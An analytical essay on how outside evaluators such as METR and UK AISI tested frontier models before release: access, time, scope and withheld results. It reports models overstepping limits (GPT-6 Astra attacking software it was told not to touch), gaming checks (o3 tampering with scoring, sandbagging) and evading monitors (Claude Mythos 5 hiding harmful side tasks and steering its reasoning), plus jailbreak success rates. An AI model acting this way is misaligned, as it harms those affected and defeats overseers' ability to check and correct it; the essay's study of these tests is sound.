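METR names all six items, although it describes its access only to the checkpoints and the reasoning and does not say what access it had to the safeguards. It identifies the final checkpoint, dates each step and gives specific reasons for doubt. It also lists what it did not assess, including the model's alignment and potential for misuse, and discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text.

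### API access to Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026, METR was asking broader questions about a developer's research. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5*, METR (2026) set out to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model.

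METR reports that it had 10 business days of access for its capability tests, through an API (the interface programs use to send requests to a model). It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Tests of this kind mainly help assess the first claim. An evaluator who finds that the model handles long research tasks well has some reason to think it would speed up Anthropic's work. The second claim is about what had already happened inside the company, so even an evaluator with excellent access to the model would need information from Anthropic to assess it.

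"API access" is also a broad phrase, since a developer can offer many versions of a model through an API. Anthropic reports in its system card that it used a "helpful-only" variant for at least one of its own tests, on simulated influence campaigns, but readers can't tell from the phrase whether METR could use that variant too. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had listed both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

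Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators. In the system card, Anthropic reports that it stayed below its own threshold of a sustained doubling in its pace of development due to AI, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". However, METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment.

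METR's summary is specific about its access, which was through the API, and about time and scope. METR also discloses that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR approved the final wording. The opening is vague about the model's version and the evaluation's reliability, because it gives only the name "Claude Opus 5.5" and calls the evaluation "preliminary".

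### GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release under unusually open conditions and published the results on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model's cyber classifiers were off. UK AISI ran every test in a simulation, so the model touched no live systems.

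UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the limits of its assignment. GPT-5.5 never carried out a complete attack of this kind, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. After UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally crossed them.

These percentages are for the model without its classifiers, one of its main protections. Users receive the model and classifiers together, and the rate for that combination depends on how many attacks the classifiers stop. If they stopped 95% of the attacks that the model would otherwise complete, the 29.2% rate would fall to about 1.5%; if they stopped half, it would fall to about 15%. UK AISI noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but these test results do not show which figure is closer to the true rate.

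A second uncertainty, which UK AISI considers the main limitation, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could distort the result in either direction, since a model may attack more freely if it believes nothing is real or act more carefully if it suspects a test. UK AISI concluded only that it is "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

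The results are still relevant to the product because the model's own restraint may not be enough if the classifiers fail or someone runs the model without them. This risk applies first to the developer, which may use the model internally before all its safeguards are in place. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards must cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by malicious people, during development and before deployment.

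Switching off safeguards is easier to justify when evaluators want to know what a model can do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions to find this out, including whether people could misuse models for cyberattacks. It did so again in a test whose results it published in December 2026, in which two versions of Astra had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed.

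The safeguards were off here too, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many other caveats. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. The institute still described the results as minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That description is right for this simulated network, where more effort or a better scaffold could only have improved the results. But the results do not show that the models could do as much against a real company with staff on watch, much less that an ordinary customer could get them to try.

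UK AISI disclosed that the classifiers were off during the September evaluation, according to Help Net Security. The news report also covers the evaluation's scope and includes a warning about simulation, which concerns the reliability of the results. It is vague about the model version, since "before its public release" could describe several checkpoints. It gives neither the duration nor any information on whether OpenAI had rights over the text.

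### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

Evaluators can get deep access to a model without the developer's permission if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, fine-tune it and look inside it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI was to publish the weights of Kimi K3, but UK AISI and CAISI could not have relied on them for their joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities, which came out before the weights did.

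Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The assessment, published on 23 July, describes the open-weight release as still to come. CAISI (2026) says the institutes ran only a selective set of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but does not disclose who hosted the model or how the setup limited testing. The service may have been too slow or too limited, or the institutes may not have wanted to send some unpublished tasks to another organisation's servers. In a separate post, AISI said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

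The selective set consisted of two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second test was "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack that UK AISI also used for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

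The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, and disclosed that the public versions have them on. The results are a fair comparison of the models' abilities, but a poor guide to how much each product would help an attacker. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its score is close to what a user could get, whereas a user of the American products would run into the system-level safeguards. The practical gap is therefore smaller than the measured one, and Kimi K3 may be more useful for some requests.

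The measured result for Kimi K3 is more likely to understate than overstate what people can do with the published weights. They can fine-tune the model for hacking, which the institutes do not report having done. The weights also give them much of the model access that AL2 and AL3 describe, and they can work without a deadline.

The assessment identifies the model version as the one released on 16 July and states the scope of the tests. On reliability, the institutes give error bars, warn that the estimate of overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark, and explain how the simulated network differs from a real one. The assessment is vague about access to Kimi K3 but specific about the safeguards on the American models. It does not mention how much time the evaluators had or who controlled the text.

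## How long the evaluators had

Evaluators who test a model before its release have a deadline, unlike those who download its weights. The deadline depends mainly on when the developer hands over the model and when it plans to launch. A few days may not be enough, even though the tasks and scaffold already exist and the runs are automated. A first run may mostly measure how badly the scaffold suits the model, and evaluators need time to notice and correct that.

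### What evaluators do with the time

The work starts with trial runs on a few tasks. In August 2024, METR described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After every action, a simple scaffold prompted the model again with a record of the steps so far. GPT-4o sometimes padded its replies with long stretches of blank space, which was usually harmless but ended the attempt in one run. Trial runs can reveal such faults, which the evaluator then fixes by changing the prompts or the scaffold. US AISI and UK AISI made two rounds of fixes for o1.

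In the full runs, METR gave GPT-4o 77 tasks that would take a person from a minute to most of a day, and ran each one ten times. It threw out fewer than 3% of the runs because something other than the model had failed.

METR had annotators read the transcripts of 152 failed runs and pick out the most important mistake in each. It judged that general improvements could easily fix 78 of these mistakes (51%), that another six needed changes specific to the task, and that 68 (45%) reflected real limits of the model. In ten failed runs where GPT-4o had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, METR also went back to that point and resampled the model's next step until the model avoided the error. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

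Writing up the results, and often having the developer read a draft, can take up much of a short evaluation period. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten days after receiving the first checkpoint and two days after OpenAI warned it about a bug.

An evaluator in a hurry will probably cut repairs and reading before full runs, because without full runs there is no score. Skipping repairs makes the score too low. In the earlier example, a model solved 20 of 50 tasks and failed 30. Suppose that half of those failures are fixable, as METR found for GPT-4o, and that four in ten of the fixable ones would become successes. The model would then solve 26 tasks, or 52% instead of 40%. The four-in-ten rate comes from ten patched runs, which are too few to estimate it precisely, and its 95% interval would put the score anywhere from about 44% to 62%. METR also chose those ten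 runs for a kind of mistake it expected to be easy to correct.

If evaluators don't read the transcripts, a score can come out too high or too low, because nobody notices broken runs or successes that the model got by cheating. Reading them also takes judgement, and METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss real failures as fixable.

### Six days with o1-preview

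METR tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, shortly before their release on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's system card, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, so it had six days, including a weekend, with o1-preview itself, the most important of the three.

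The evaluators' week with an early version of o1-preview was useful practice, but the model was still changing. In OpenAI's own tests, a near-final version solved 26.7% of hacking challenges aimed at high-school students, and the final version solved 43.0%.

With METR's basic scaffold, the new models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, but they seemed better than public models at writing code in one step and making sensible plans. METR therefore built a scaffold in which the new models advised other models, and had the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold had limited o1-preview more than the others.

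METR also tested the o1-preview agent on seven difficult AI research tasks, and it made real progress on two. It did somewhat worse than the best public model, but METR considered the comparison imprecise because of problems with the speed of the API.

METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do. The card gives three reasons: the models reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR thought that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits. It ran out of time before further fixes stopped helping, which would have begun to suggest an upper limit. METR's one-line summary includes this uncertainty alongside the finding that the models did not exceed the best public model, which would be too reassuring on its own.

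OpenAI's summary of this evaluation labels and dates each model version METR received, and it states the limits on time, scope and reliability. It is vague about access, since it doesn't describe the safeguards or say whether METR could read the raw chain of thought. It doesn't mention who controlled the text.

### Seven days with GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a large model without the step-by-step reasoning of the o1 series. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its system card that METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days and ran "quick experiments" on its autonomy and AI research tasks. METR used a scaffold it had optimized for o1. The card does not report any attempt to adapt the scaffold to GPT-4.5, although tests of o1-preview had shown that such changes can matter a lot. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at around 30 minutes.

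OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal test results and helped to interpret them. METR's scores seemed in line with OpenAI's, which placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. This made METR's findings more robust, according to the card, and METR saw checking a developer's results as a promising approach. Such a check is an efficient use of a short week, because a large disagreement would have suggested a fault in one side's tests. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both sides could have missed the same ability and OpenAI shared only some of its results.

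The card warns that outsiders can give only "limited safety assurances" by testing a fully trained model. It suggests that stronger assurances may require tests during development, tests for sandbagging and an allowance for abilities the evaluator failed to draw out. More time with the finished model would have helped with the last two but could not have replaced tests during development.

The statement specifies the limits on time and scope but is vague about the model version and access. The card also identifies specific gaps in what such a test can reliably establish. It does not state who controlled the text, though it refers to METR's tasks as "our" tasks, so METR may have drafted that sentence itself.

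### Fifteen days with o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. The system card reports that METR's work on earlier checkpoints "spanned 15 days" (OpenAI, 2025). According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR's own report gives "only three weeks". The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it was. If it counted GPT-4.5's seven days the same way, METR had that model for more than a calendar week.

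METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. It also found that o3 cheated in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one RE-Bench task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored successful cheating as zero, but if no one had checked, those five runs would have been counted as implausibly good results.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the work "in a relatively short time" and used only simple scaffolds. METR expected more elicitation to raise the scores. It also wrote that testing capabilities before release is not enough to manage the risks.

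Another limit had little to do with time. METR noticed nothing in o3's outputs that suggested deliberate sandbagging, but the card says that sandbagging might not be visible there and that detecting it reliably will probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. If METR couldn't read that reasoning, much of the uncertainty would have remained even after another month with the same access.

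The card names the limits on time, scope and reliability. It is vague about the model version, because it calls the models METR tested "earlier checkpoints", and about access, which it describes only as "a subset" of internal results and some context. It is also vague about who controlled the text, because it says that OpenAI wrote the summary of METR's report but not whether METR approved the summary.

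### The press reports of April 2025

Five days before the release of o3, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers were worried about OpenAI releasing its technology without sufficient safeguards. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days for evaluations, and that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that a current tester called this "reckless".

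When a journalist asked OpenAI about the story soon afterwards, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first applied that version to o3 and o4-mini.

The published statements support part of this account. The seven-day period for GPT-4.5 is close to what the anonymous testers described. But such short periods were not new in the spring of 2025, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024. METR also had about twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5.

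The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to check. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released that model, but miclchen found no public figure for how long they had access. Those experts were also red-teaming, which means probing the model freely for weaknesses rather than running a fixed set of tasks. Red-teamers had access to the o1 models from early August to mid-September, much longer than METR did. A fall from six months to a few days may therefore be partly due to comparing two kinds of work.

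### Calendar time, staff effort and computing

The table below combines the periods already described with others from a list by miclchen, who compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked it. The list includes only tests with a stated or approximate duration, so it may not be representative.

| Evaluator | Model | Time as stated |
|---|---|---|
| METR | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | 26 August to 9 September |
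| US AISI and UK AISI | o1, December 2024 | "A limited period of access" |
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Most of the work "in a single week" |
| METR | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days, or three weeks |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days from 13 November |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | One week, with at least two to three days of red-teaming |
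| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three working days |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 2 to 9 April, for two checkpoints |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 business days |

All of the stated periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice calls appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Apollo Research had so little time with Claude Opus 4.6 that it gave no formal assessment of the model.

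Readers can place a test of three working days near the lightest of UK AISI's own tiers, but they can't place one described only as lasting "a limited period". Google's phrase for the length of outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro, "a number of weeks", is only slightly more informative. A start date alone gives only the maximum time available. For example, UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, but it may not have had all seven days to test, as miclchen points out about such cases.

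Even an exact number of days doesn't show how many people worked on a test, and a larger team can read far more transcripts in the same time. CAISI's two to three days of red-teaming give some idea of the work done within its week, and METR's comment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a rougher idea. OpenAI's accounts of METR's work on o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 don't give the number of staff or hours. The *Frontier Risk Report* gives only the months of its window, February to March 2026.

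Computing capacity is a third limit. Suppose an evaluator plans 770 runs, as METR did for GPT-4o, and each takes two hours. The runs take a little over three days if the developer's API can handle 20 at once, but 16 days if it can handle only four. In that case, a six-day testing period is too short however many people are available.

Evaluators also decide how much text a model may process in each attempt, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In the comments on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a reader asked whether o3 had a limit of 16 million tokens per task while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two million. If so, the higher limit might have accounted for part of o3's lead, about 90 minutes against 54. METR's Lucas Sato did not dispute the figures. He replied that METR had chosen two million as high enough not to hold a model back, and that performance seemed to level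 off quite early, so he mostly didn't expect a higher limit to help much. He conceded that the two million limit might be out of date.

METR's results support his first point, since GPT-4o's performance improved less than people's did with a larger budget. Newer models, such as Claude Mythos Preview in UK AISI's tests, may benefit more from a larger budget.

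## What was tested, what was left out and what was withheld

More time and a larger budget improve only the tests that an evaluator decides to run. In an earlier example, an evaluator planned 60 tasks and dropped the ten on biology. If the evaluator had no biologist and never ran those ten tasks, biology is an untested risk, and nobody knows how the model would have done. If the evaluator ran them as multiple-choice questions, although the worry is about laboratory work, the score has a missing condition, and the reader has to judge how far it applies to that work. If the evaluator ran the tasks but left the score out of the statement, the evaluator knows how the model did, but the result is unpublished.

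Evaluators need a new test to cover an untested risk and a more realistic test to cover a missing condition. If they leave a result unpublished, they can at least say in a sentence that it exists. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the risk was tested.

### The joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first joint report by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes has all three gaps. The institutes published it on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model they tested, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran their tests separately and covered biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards.

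In biology, US AISI used five of the eight LAB-Bench question sets, as it later did for o1. The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well as they did on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it had programming tools.

The table gives the main results for cybersecurity and for software and AI development. As before, a model passed a cyber task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

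| Test | Evaluator | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (Cybench) | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 cyber tasks for a technical person without security skills | UK AISI | 90% | 82% |
| 14 cyber tasks for someone with one to three years in security | UK AISI | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (MLAgentBench), average score | US AISI | 57% | 48% or 46% |
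| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% |
| Machine learning | UK AISI | 5% | 0% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% |

Most of these differences are small. The model solved 13 Cybench challenges, while the best comparison model solved 14. On the 14 harder British tasks, it solved five and the best comparison model solved four. US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet on MLAgentBench. The older Sonnet's score is 48% in the summary but 46% in the detailed results. The institutes also listed OpenAI's o1-preview as a comparison model but left it out of the software and AI development results, so the "best" comparison model in those results is the better of the older Sonnet and GPT-4o.

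The safeguards results were much clearer. US AISI sent the model harmful requests from a public set called HarmBench and had another model grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. When staff asked directly, 98% of the answers got the lowest grade. With each of four jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse), at least half of the answers got a 4 or 5. UK AISI reused a jailbreak it had written for the older Sonnet. The upgraded model complied with 77.8% of UK AISI's HarmBench requests on a single attempt and with 97.8% at least once in five. When the model worked as an agent, a different attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

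The institutes disclosed that they had left several risks untested. UK AISI did not assess three of the nine cyber skills it had identified as relevant to risk: social engineering, malicious code and knowledge of critical infrastructure. None of its tasks required the skills of a state-backed attacker. US AISI tested practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. Neither institute assessed protections outside the AI system.

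They also partly checked two missing conditions. Real attackers can help a model when it gets stuck, so UK AISI staff gave it hints or corrected its steps on three tasks that it had failed alone. On one, it regularly found two of the three weaknesses but could not exploit the last one even with hints. On another, it made a correct plan but could not carry it out. It failed the third even with the right strategy and part of the code. This is limited evidence that the low score on harder tasks was not just due to the model working alone. Attackers can also let a model run for longer. When US AISI cut the number of steps allowed on Cybench from 100 to 50, the upgraded Sonnet's success rate fell by less than 1%, so a higher limit would probably have added little.

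### The missing biology results

The institutes' report included biology results only from US AISI, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out on the day the report was published. UK AISI stated in the report that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time". The same notice appears in US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the shorter account on NIST's website. Neither text gives a reason.

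UK AISI could have explained in one more sentence why it withheld the results, but it didn't. It may have found them alarming or too weak to publish, it may have feared that the details would help someone, or Anthropic may have asked for a redaction. UK AISI used the same sentence a month later for o1, a different company's model, so a general policy is more likely than a reaction to Sonnet's results. But the policy can't have been to withhold all biology results, because UK AISI had published some for its colour-labelled models in May 2024. Perhaps it objected to attaching such results to a named product.

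US AISI's results are a poor substitute for UK AISI's biology results, because US AISI used public multiple-choice questions and readers do not know whether UK AISI's tests were harder or closer to dangerous work. Readers also do not know who saw UK AISI's results. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release but do not say whether these included UK AISI's work on biology.

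The institutes identify the model by its name in Anthropic's API, "claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022". The exact version is less clear because they date the release to 10 October in one place and 22 October in another, and warn that they had a "pre-deployment version". They only partly describe their access. In an appendix, they disclose that US AISI used a non-public "helpful-only" version of the model to grade answers, but they don't say whether they also used it in the biology and cyber tests. They describe the time they had vaguely, as "a limited period". They state the scope of the tests, acknowledge the unpublished biology findings, and report standard errors and known faults in the data. They don't say who controlled the text of the report.

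### The Center for AI Policy's reading

The Center for AI Policy, a group that wanted Congress to formally authorise the American institute, found the report alarming. It wrote that the model, when given the right tools, could match and sometimes exceed human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, which could help someone engineer a harmful pathogen, and that public jailbreaks had defeated the safeguards in most cases. The group argued that failing key safety tests like this would lead to a recall in any other industry.

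The report supports the claims about safeguards and sequences, but the sequence claim covers only one of five question sets. US AISI considered cloning and laboratory protocols just as relevant to biological risk, and the model did significantly worse than experts on both. Tools had no clear effect on the model's cloning score. The group mentioned none of this, and it called the model's capabilities "dangerous" although the published tests did not cover weapons knowledge.

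One result that the group did not cite supports its worry about strong abilities behind weak safeguards. UK AISI used difficult but harmless science questions to check whether its main jailbreak made the model less capable. The model answered 60.6% correctly without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it. A user who got past the safeguards would therefore have had a model about as capable as before.

The recall argument is weaker. A product can fail a safety test only if someone has set a pass mark, and the institutes set none. They wrote, as they later did for o1, that their results do not show whether a system is safe or appropriate for release. They also found the weak safeguards consistent with earlier research on other public systems, so a recall on these grounds would have affected much of the industry. The group might accept that, since it was even more worried about Anthropic's competitors.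 The group did not mention the unpublished British results, although they gave worried readers a good reason to ask for more.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a network without defenders

By 2026, UK AISI's cyber tests were much harder, and the conditions missing from them mattered more. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published that April, reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time. No model had completed challenges at that level before April 2025.

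Each of those challenges tests a specific skill, but a real attack combines many, so UK AISI also used its simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The simulated network had no defensive software or active defenders, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. In a well-defended company, staff might notice an intruder and lock it out before it finished the attack. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered. It wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

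The result therefore probably overstates how well the model would do against a company with good security. However, UK AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. As with the later Zero Energy tests, the result is a minimum only for the simulated network.

The model's one clear failure was on "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower" in May, so readers who saw only the earlier failures might have been wrongly reassured.

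The post gives only the model's product name, so the exact version is unclear. It states the scope of the tests and addresses their reliability by describing the missing defences, the effect of the token limit and the variation in results between runs. It does not state what access the evaluators had, how long they had for testing or who controlled the text of the post.

### What the headlines kept

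Four headlines about the Mythos Preview tests did not mention that defenders and software were missing from the tests, or that setting off alarms carried no penalty. Three of them did make clear that the news came from a test.

The exception was Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The word "unprecedented" does not appear in UK AISI's post, although the quotation marks suggest that it does. UK AISI wrote of "a step up" over earlier models, though "unprecedented" is a defensible description of the first model to complete the simulation. The article reports that the conditions were controlled and that the model had instructions and access, but it omits the other three caveats.

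McCann (2026), in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, was more sceptical about the same results, and the subheading said the model's cyber skills might be "just a modest step forward". In May, when UK AISI published its results for the newer checkpoint, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* said the model had cleared "all" of the institute's simulations, of which there were two, both without defences. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, claimed less in the headline and gave the number of successful attempts on each range.

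Journalists may be more likely to report a caveat when it is in the same sentence as the finding. Computing's article quotes UK AISI's statement that the model could attack "vulnerable networks" when "explicitly directed and given network access", so it includes those conditions. It leaves out that the test network had no defenders, which UK AISI said several paragraphs later, under a separate heading. One article is weak evidence, but an evaluator loses nothing by writing "3 of 10 attempts, on a network with no defenders".

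### Whether anyone would notice Claude Mythos 5 misbehaving

By June 2026 UK AISI had a simulated network, "Doing Life", with some of the defences that its tests in April had lacked. It is similar to the earlier network, "The Last Ones", but has antivirus software on every machine, no outdated network protocols and protection against tampering with traffic. It still has nobody responding to the attack. Anthropic published the institute's conclusions in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which is available to the public with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, but no model has completed "Doing Life", where the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. Even basic defences therefore seem to make a difference, though perhaps not a large one.

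UK AISI also studied how easily people or software could notice Mythos 5 doing something harmful. This work was narrow, with two evaluations and two comparison models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. In the first evaluation, the model had to do an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one, and another model monitored its actions. Against a weak monitor, Mythos 5 completed more than 60% of the harmful tasks. Given one harmful run and one harmless run, that monitor would rate the harmful one as more suspicious less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger monitor did substantially better but still missed some attacks.

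The second evaluation measured whether the model could follow instructions about its own written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might be able to hide its plans from anyone reading that reasoning. Mythos 5 succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. The results depend heavily on the prompt, and UK AISI found that a better one greatly raised the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It also gave Anthropic a prompt for the company's own version of the test.

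UK AISI concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. UK AISI's evidence is good for the comparison with Opus 4.8 but mixed for the comparison with Mythos Preview, which had more control over its reasoning than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than recent Opus models. In Anthropic's own tests, however, Mythos 5 was worse than Mythos Preview at secretly completing harmful tasks, and Anthropic judged Mythos 5 about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. Anthropic thinks the two organisations most likely disagreed because they used different tasks and monitors.

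UK AISI did not test Anthropic's actual monitoring. Its results can help rank the models under its own monitors, but they don't show how likely Anthropic would be to miss real sabotage. UK AISI disclosed this, and also that its tasks were simple, its elicitation was limited and it took no measures to counter evaluation awareness.

In a third line of work, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 impossible tasks to see whether it would cheat or deceive. The institute's two-sentence disclosure stated this purpose and explained that it was not publishing the results because limited time and concerns about evaluation awareness had left it unsure how to interpret them. In 2024, the institute had disclosed only that it was not publishing its biology findings.

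The monitorability statement is vague about the model version ("a pre-release checkpoint") and the time available ("limited time"). It specifies access to the full chain of thought, scope and reliability, but omits the state of the safeguards. Control of the text is unclear because Anthropic presents the conclusions as UK AISI's without saying whether Anthropic could edit them. AISI lists no separate post on these tests, so Anthropic's card seems to contain the only public account.

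### What an evaluator can reasonably keep back

The institutes were clearly right to keep the jailbreaks in the Sonnet report private. UK AISI had written its main jailbreak for the older model, and it worked unaltered on the new one, so printing it would have given readers a working attack on a product that had been out for four weeks. Instead, the institutes labelled the jailbreaks, disclosed that they had anonymised the details, and published the success rates. Outsiders can't repeat the tests, but they still learn that the safeguards were weak. UK AISI also had reason to keep most of its cyber tasks private, since a model trained on published tasks might remember the answers. It published descriptions of six of the tasks as examples.

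The case for withholding a score is weaker. US AISI reported that a model did worse than experts on laboratory protocols, and nobody could learn to make a pathogen from that result. Publishing a very high score for a named model could do some harm, because a malicious user would learn which product to try. But an evaluator can avoid most of that harm and still disclose that it ran the test, roughly what kind it was, and whether the developer received the result.

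Explaining why a score was withheld can be harder. If an evaluator withheld only alarming scores and explained that they were hazardous, readers would learn that the model had scored high. The evaluator could avoid this by adopting a rule before testing, such as never publishing biology scores for a named model, and stating it in every report. Readers could then infer nothing about the model from a missing score. UK AISI's identical sentences about Sonnet and o1 would be consistent with such a rule, but the institute stated none in either report, so readers cannot rule out that both models did worryingly well.

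## What the statements said about the reliability of their results

An evaluator can test the right checkpoint, record every success correctly and still publish a score far above or below what the model can do. Four causes recur in the statements: weak elicitation, cheating, evaluation awareness and a shortage of hard tasks.

### Which way each problem pushes a score

Weak elicitation makes a capability score too low, as the tool-calling faults in o1 probably did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives newer examples. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold used compaction, which keeps the relevant parts of a long task's record as the task goes on. In one UK AISI test, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit.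 OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a score a lower bound.

Cheating, also called reward hacking, inflates a model's score if nobody notices it, as o3's tampering with a test's scoring would have done. In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear examples of cheating in its own tests. Evaluators can count the cheating runs they catch as failures, as METR does, but this may make the score too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

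The effect of evaluation awareness depends on what the evaluator is measuring. In a capability test, a model that expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences may deliberately score lower (sandbag). In a test of behaviour, a model that recognises the test will usually look better than it is, though it can also look worse.

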